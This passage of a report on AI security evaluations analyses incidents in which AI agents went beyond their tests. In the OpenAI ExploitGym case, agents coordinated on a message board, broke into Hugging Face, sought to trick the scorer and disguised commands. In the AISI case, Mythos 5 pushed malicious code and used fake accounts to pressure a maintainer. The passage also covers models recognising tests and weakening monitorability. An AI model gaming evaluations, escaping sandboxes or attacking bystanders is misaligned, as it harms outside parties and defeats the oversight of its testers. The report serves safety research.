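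| 4–7 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | OpenAI found the intrusion, took the service offline, added protections and resumed testing |
| 8–13 July | Built a new message board, reached the internet again and broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI did not know that its agents were responsible |
| 16–17 July | | Hugging Face announced a break-in, and OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
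| 19–21 July | Broke into more of OpenAI's own infrastructure | An alert led OpenAI to its agents. It linked them to Hugging Face on 20 July and told the public the next day |

The staff who investigated in June already knew about the message board, but OpenAI says the board's significance was not apparent in early July to the leaders responsible for incident response. Better attack software would not have fixed that. Like the Chinese team that paused the weather sensors, OpenAI's staff had found something serious, and the organisation did not act on it in time.

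#### Why the agents did it

Many of the agents had tasks they could not complete. OpenAI found that 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198. Some were probably impossible, which was a mistake in the evaluation.

The two accounts differ on what the agents were looking for from Hugging Face. OpenAI describes them as looking for solutions to their tasks. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how ExploitGym's scorer worked, so that they could trick it. Greenblatt lists both reasons and describes the scorer as the more common one. The difference matters for test design because keeping the solutions out of reach would deter an agent looking for them, but not one that targets the evaluation itself by trying to trick the scorer.

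Within hours, the agents had found a way to generate the right answer to any task without doing the work. They did not use it because they thought the scorer would also read their transcripts and disqualify cheats. METR believes OpenAI had never implemented such a check, so cheating would have earned a passing score, and the agents attacked another company partly to get around a safeguard that did not exist. This makes ExploitGym scores an unreliable measure of hacking skill, just as counting failed jailbreaks as successes makes jailbreak scores unreliable.

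#### What a threat model would have needed

A threat model limited to outsiders would miss this incident at OpenAI, because the adversary was the system under test, which already had permission to use the internal service. Some of the frameworks described earlier do treat a model as a possible threat, but identifying the model as an adversary would not have been enough here.

OpenAI had considered that an agent might try to connect to the internet, since it built the sandboxes to prevent uncontrolled connections. But it underestimated the agents' capabilities because it did not foresee that agents on separate tasks would cooperate, or that they would find new flaws in the service they shared. It also needed to protect more than its own network and test results, since the worst harm fell on another company.

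OpenAI concludes that organisations should stop assuming that a sophisticated attack needs continuous human direction, or that human limits on attention and coordination will constrain it. It expects criminals to use groups of agents deliberately. This is a forecast, but the incident is good evidence that the capability exists.

#### Whether a test could have found it

Scanners such as garak and PyRIT would have helped little, because the agents were given an ordinary task and the danger came from how they pursued it. A conventional security test of the internal service might have found some of the flaws, although nobody had reported them before.

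After the incident, OpenAI tested for the behaviour directly by building an evaluation of how often a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate fell by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software of OpenAI's commercial products. This is encouraging for customers, though OpenAI has an interest in the result. A team could build a similar test in Inspect by giving agents an unsolvable task and placing a decoy system within reach.

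Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran five leading models through 475 test runs each, and that all five cheated. One model, given a task that a setup error had made unsolvable, ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own evaluation systems. When asked afterwards, the models admitted wrongdoing less than half the time, so testers can't rely on questioning them.

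A short test of a single agent could still give false reassurance. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the message board when they had harder tasks and more room to reason. Messages from other agents also drew them away from their assignments, and a single-agent test has no such messages.

Testers also need a record that the agents cannot change. The Cloud Security Alliance advises comparing what an agent says with its tool calls, but the ExploitGym agents developed a way to make one command look like another. METR found such false outputs in about 7% of the transcripts it examined, all of them small trials. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding, though the two may refer to different records.

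#### How independent the investigation was

Greenblatt and two METR staff members spent six days at OpenAI. They relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to read about 1,300 extremely long transcripts. OpenAI chose which dates they could examine and could redact anything that was not already public. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. METR stands by its conclusions but acknowledges that wanting companies to remain willing to invite investigators affected some decisions about the report.

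The investigators were not allowed to assess OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the damage or the planned fixes. So although there is independent evidence of what the agents did, only OpenAI has explained why nobody stopped them. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's account covers what happened before and after the attack, while METR focused on the week of 7 to 13 July.

### Two more evaluations that reached outsiders

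AISI had its own incident in July 2026. It had given agents internet access during a cyber evaluation because a real attacker would have it. AISI (2026) reports that, in the most severe case, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project. It also created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer, who had nothing to do with the test, into accepting the code. No real-world harm followed.

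AISI wanted the model to behave like an attacker, so it expected adversarial behavior. But the evaluation also needed its own threat model, which should have included bystanders among those to protect and set clear limits on what an agent could reach.

AISI could test for this with existing methods, at least once it knew what to look for. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the evaluation in simulation. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, if asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers gave similar results, although the problem was particularly prominent in Mythos 5.

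AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations after the incident. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), AISI tightened internet access, began monitoring runs in real time, reconsidered how it designs the tests, and resumed most of its work around the start of October. In a statement covering several of the summer's incidents, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre also called for real-time oversight and warned that detecting incidents afterwards would not be enough.

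Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during evaluations. The same outside partner had built all four evaluations. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the real internet without the testers realising. Checking for an open connection before the run should have revealed the mistake, and that check needs no AI tool.

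People disagree about how much the misconfiguration explains. Nathan Calvin, a critic quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, says Anthropic told Congress that the incidents were best understood as a result of the misconfiguration rather than as evidence of misaligned goals, and later retreated from that claim. An open connection gave the models the opportunity, but the AISI experiments suggest that a model's belief that it is in a simulation does little to excuse its behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model reasons that nothing is real.

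### Models that recognise tests

An alignment evaluation tests whether a model acts as its developer intends. A model may behave well in one because it suspects a test, and that behaviour may not carry over to ordinary use. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. In the technical report behind that post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that many of the properties that let people catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than the team expected.

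Models that recognise a test can behave worse in it than in real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models that often reasoned about being evaluated respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that scored better in the tests still tended to do better in use. On this evidence, a test can help a buyer choose between two models, but the failure rate it measures may be higher or lower than the product's.

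Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) concluded that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought that this was probably right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of safeguards or training. Their reassurance would weaken as models improve. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The review was brief and relied only on Anthropic's report, which lists as a limitation that models may recognize tests without this being detected. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but METR says that it removed nothing.

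### What incident records leave out

Many incidents probably never become public, because someone first has to notice them. Anthropic found three of its four incidents by searching about 141,000 old transcripts. The search missed the fourth, from January 2026, which staff found in August while collecting transcripts for METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. A company without detailed records of its email assistant's actions could not do even the first search. METR has asked AI companies to log such incidents systematically and has documented dozens more across the major developers, according to The Decoder.

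Published cases are also an unusual sample. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI had full transcripts and specialists to study them, and an AI that breaks out of a test attracts far more attention than a stolen customer list. A criminal who steals data through a hidden instruction has no reason to announce it, and the victim may stay quiet or never learn how the data got out. The prominence of these three cases therefore does not mean that evaluations cause more harm than everyday use.

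The most serious gap for estimating risk is the lack of a count of failed attacks. With one, analysts could interpret the low number of prompt injections in OWASP's incident records. Contest results do include failed attacks, but the contestants in Dziemian's study had information that a real outsider would lack.

Anthropic's scan of 481 million transcripts doesn't provide a failure rate either. Many of the transcripts had nothing to do with hacking, so dividing the four incidents by the total would be a poor estimate of the risk in a cyber evaluation. For the email assistant, companies that filter incoming messages could provide the most useful figures by publishing how many hidden instructions they blocked, how many got through, and what the assistant did next.
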